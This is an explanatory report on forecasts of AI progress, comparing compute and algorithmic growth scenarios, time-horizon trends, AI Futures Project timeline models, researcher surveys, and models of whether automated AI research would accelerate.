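The effective-compute formula can combine most of the trends in spending, chips and methods. The first row of the next table uses the growth rates from earlier examples. In the second row, growth in training compute slows to 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. In the third, the gain from methods also slows to 1.6× a year, the rate in small models of fixed size, because some methods improve efficiency mainly when training runs get bigger.

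| Scenario | Training compute | Methods | Effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present growth | 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.18 | 2.6 years |
| Compute slows | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 0.88 | 3.4 years |
| Compute and methods slow | 2.5× | 1.6× | 4× | 0.60 | 5.0 years |

Slower compute growth alone reduces the pace by about a quarter. If methods also improve more slowly, the pace falls by half, though effective compute still quadruples every year. Slower compute growth has a smaller effect if methods contribute more than assumed in the table. With Ho's guess of 10× a year for methods, the same slowdown in compute growth cuts the total by 18%, from 1.70 to 1.40 orders of magnitude a year.

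### What an Apollo-sized budget would add

NASA took 4.4% of federal spending in 1966. The same share of today's federal budget of roughly $7 trillion would be about $310 billion a year. If the government gave all of it to one developer that would otherwise spend $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI plans to in 2026, the developer's budget would grow sevenfold. If the increase took five years, as NASA's did, it would add 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Growth in the second scenario would rise from 0.88 to 1.05 orders of magnitude a year, still below the present pace. After five years the budget would stop rising and growth would return to 0.88, or fall further if Congress cut the program as it cut Apollo.

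Even this estimate is generous, because private budgets are growing too. If OpenAI's budget kept tripling, it would reach $450 billion in 2028, and an extra $310 billion would then gain about three months of progress in the second scenario. The gain would be smaller if the money were spread across the whole industry. The four largest American investors may spend $1 trillion in 2027, so $310 billion would add 31% to their spending and gain about seven weeks, if it didn't push up the price of chips.

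### Extending a trend line

The simplest way to forecast is to extend past trends. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month around September 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they will reach it around June 2028.

Extending a trend line means assuming that cheaper chips, better methods, bigger budgets and competition will together keep producing the same growth. Because the trend line doesn't separate their effects, we can't use it to predict what would happen if one of them changed.

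Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to answer that question for compute. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. F is a function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. A higher β means that ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Because algorithmic progress therefore also depends on compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

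This assumption is stricter than the one in the second scenario above, where compute slowed but methods didn't. Slowing compute from 5× to 2.5× a year cuts its growth rate by 43% on a logarithmic scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the gain from methods would then fall from 3× to 1.9× a year, for a total of 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, close to the third scenario.

A test of the model compared language models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and the fit was good over about four orders of magnitude. But the curve flattened somewhat at the top, and two families are not much evidence.

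The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans as reported in 2025, which implied that its compute would grow at nearly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are longest for the hardest milestones because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown.

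Those dates now look too late. Time horizons have since been doubling about twice as fast as the seven-month trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from. Compute hasn't been growing twice as fast, so their model can't explain the change. At the present rate, AI models would reach month-long tasks before the slowdown begins. The forecasting model may still be a good guide to later milestones if a shortage of compute holds back research. Whitfill and colleagues assume it does, and say their forecast applies only until AI can speed up research without more compute.

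### Modelling the research itself

The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts from the inputs to research. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that an AI developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

The group's simple version uses only three numbers, all best guesses by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. He estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make programmers 20 times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

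The predicted date is sensitive to the first two numbers. If AI was making programmers only 20% faster in August 2026, the date is later, about May 2029. If the extra speed doubles every three and a half months, a rate that Lifland and colleagues derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is earlier, about November 2027.

The full model also simulates growth in compute and human staff, and it lets automation speed up the research that leads to further automation. The August version added the time a developer needs to train a new model before benefiting from a better method, which made very sudden acceleration less likely. The group also made separate forecasts from time horizons and from revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date.

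The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* represents cheaper training as better software and more computing per dollar. It accounts for rivalry only by assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its forecasts exclude any deliberate slowdown.

Three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier because METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance.

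They now forecast a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
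| Extending the speed-up gained per point of measured ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The forecasters all expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

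The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company, much of it from the company's own staff. The 1.7× is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range (1.3×), an 80% share for AI would mean a speed-up of only about 1.24×, and the group would have had much less reason to change its forecast.

### Asking people

In surveys and panels, people give a date or a probability. Each respondent makes their own assumptions about cost, compute and rivalry, so the average doesn't show what would change the answer. The spread of answers shows how much respondents disagree.

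Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two AI researchers' forecasts as of late November. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI that is more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Earlier in the year, Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected it by 2030.

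The METR report influenced several of these forecasts. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three and cites the report as the main recent influence on his estimate. Forecasters who move in the same direction after reading the same report don't independently confirm it.

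### When the feedback loop accelerates

The earliest dates all depend on the idea that better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Davidson divides this loop into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more research work.
2. More research work increases the total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments.
3. More research effort produces a more capable model.

Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first stage most. Anthropic's models improved by about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate, and the research work they could do seems to have grown much more than Davidson would have expected from that improvement. The findings provide less evidence about the second stage, where compute could still become a bottleneck. The third stage looks slightly stronger. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should revise their view of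 this stage most, because they have to explain why the same effort produced more progress, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its staff or its compute for experiments.

A loop like this accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, as Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains. As software improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but the next improvement also becomes harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though the loop continues.

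The table shows an example in which AI does all the research and compute is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 44 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 30 months |
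| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 17 months |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared software improvements with the growth in research effort behind them, measured by the number of human researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1.

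In the past, though, researchers and compute grew together, whereas in this example only the number of researchers grows. If the estimates of r describe both growing together, holding compute fixed means multiplying r by 0.55, the exponent on researchers' output in Greenblatt's formula. That would lower the range from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.7 to 1.05, so the loop would slow down at the low end and barely accelerate at the high end.

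### Superintelligence within a year?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its Anthropic report, made the most dramatic forecast of November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) first estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled.

Training compute is not growing any faster, so all the extra speed has to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. Assuming growth of 5× for compute and 3× for methods would give 3.5 times instead. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if compute and labour matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the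 estimated increase in labour to roughly 10 times. That is close to the 12 times in the staff polls that METR largely discounted.

Cotra's first step also lowers an earlier estimate, based on Anthropic's output of code, that AI was making research 1.8 times as fast by spring 2026. If that speed-up applies only to methods, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast.

Cotra then extends the trend. It took about a year's worth of progress to go from a modest speed-up to double the pace. At the new pace, the same amount of progress takes six months and doubles the pace again. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks. If the halving continued forever, these times would add up to one year, by which point the pace would be infinite. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and expects progress to reach a limit on software efficiency first, but thinks the limit is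 very far away.

The result depends on every doubling of the pace requiring the same amount of progress. If each one instead required twice as much as the last, the next doubling would need two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which takes one year at today's doubled pace. The one after that would need four years' worth, which takes another year at four times the old pace. The pace would double every year, which is extraordinarily fast, but after one year the pace would be only twice today's instead of infinite. We can't tell from one observed doubling which of these patterns is right.

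The starting point may be wrong too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and compute makes research three times as fast, while tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

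### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a laboratory short of compute can compensate with more or better AI researchers, who might plan experiments more carefully. If it is close to zero, extra researchers add little until the laboratory gets more chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite results with two models. In its main model, researchers and compute replace each other easily. In the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest training runs, they can barely replace each other (the elasticity of substitution is about zero), which would rule out an explosion driven by AI labour alone.

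The disagreement is about whether small experiments are enough. Some methods show their value only in large runs, which supports the pessimistic model. But researchers can use a series of small runs to predict the results of a large one, and better AI researchers might do this more skilfully. Davidson reports that METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. However, METR wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

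*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the existing estimates inconclusive and suggests how to improve them. Ideally, a developer would randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. An easier method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling the researchers alone, compute would be the bottleneck.

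Even if the loop doesn't accelerate, automating research would give a one-time boost to the pace of progress. In an earlier version of the same article, Davidson estimated that the pace would increase by a factor of two to three.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra and Davidson's older forecasts came close on how much developers would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but underestimated how fast methods would improve, according to a review quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expected methods to improve 30% a year, while the review puts the actual gain at 200%, or 3× a year. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7× and 243×.

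In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) compared three growth rates for time horizons. The next table starts from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 and extends each rate to November 2026.

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Horizon predicted for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 7.5 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 10 hours |
| 2025 | 135 days | 23 hours |

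The best public models reached 27 hours, although METR had changed its tasks. The most recent trend therefore predicted progress well, while the long-run average was far too slow. Greenblatt's forecast of AI's effect on research in 2026 was less accurate, falling well below the 1.7 times implied by METR's report. In the 2025 article, Greenblatt also thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. It is too early to judge that forecast.

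*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, AI's contribution to research in early 2026 was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while developers' revenue was at 80% of its predicted level and later overtook it. Part of the shortfall in research arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Because the same forecasters judged this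 input to be far behind schedule and then well ahead of it within a year, it is a weak basis for precise dates.

*AI 2027* also made a wrong prediction about national rivalry, that the Chinese government would combine the country's AI projects and make acquiring compute a high priority by mid-2026. The group saw no sign of this in August. But the scenario was roughly right in putting China's best models about six months behind the American frontier.
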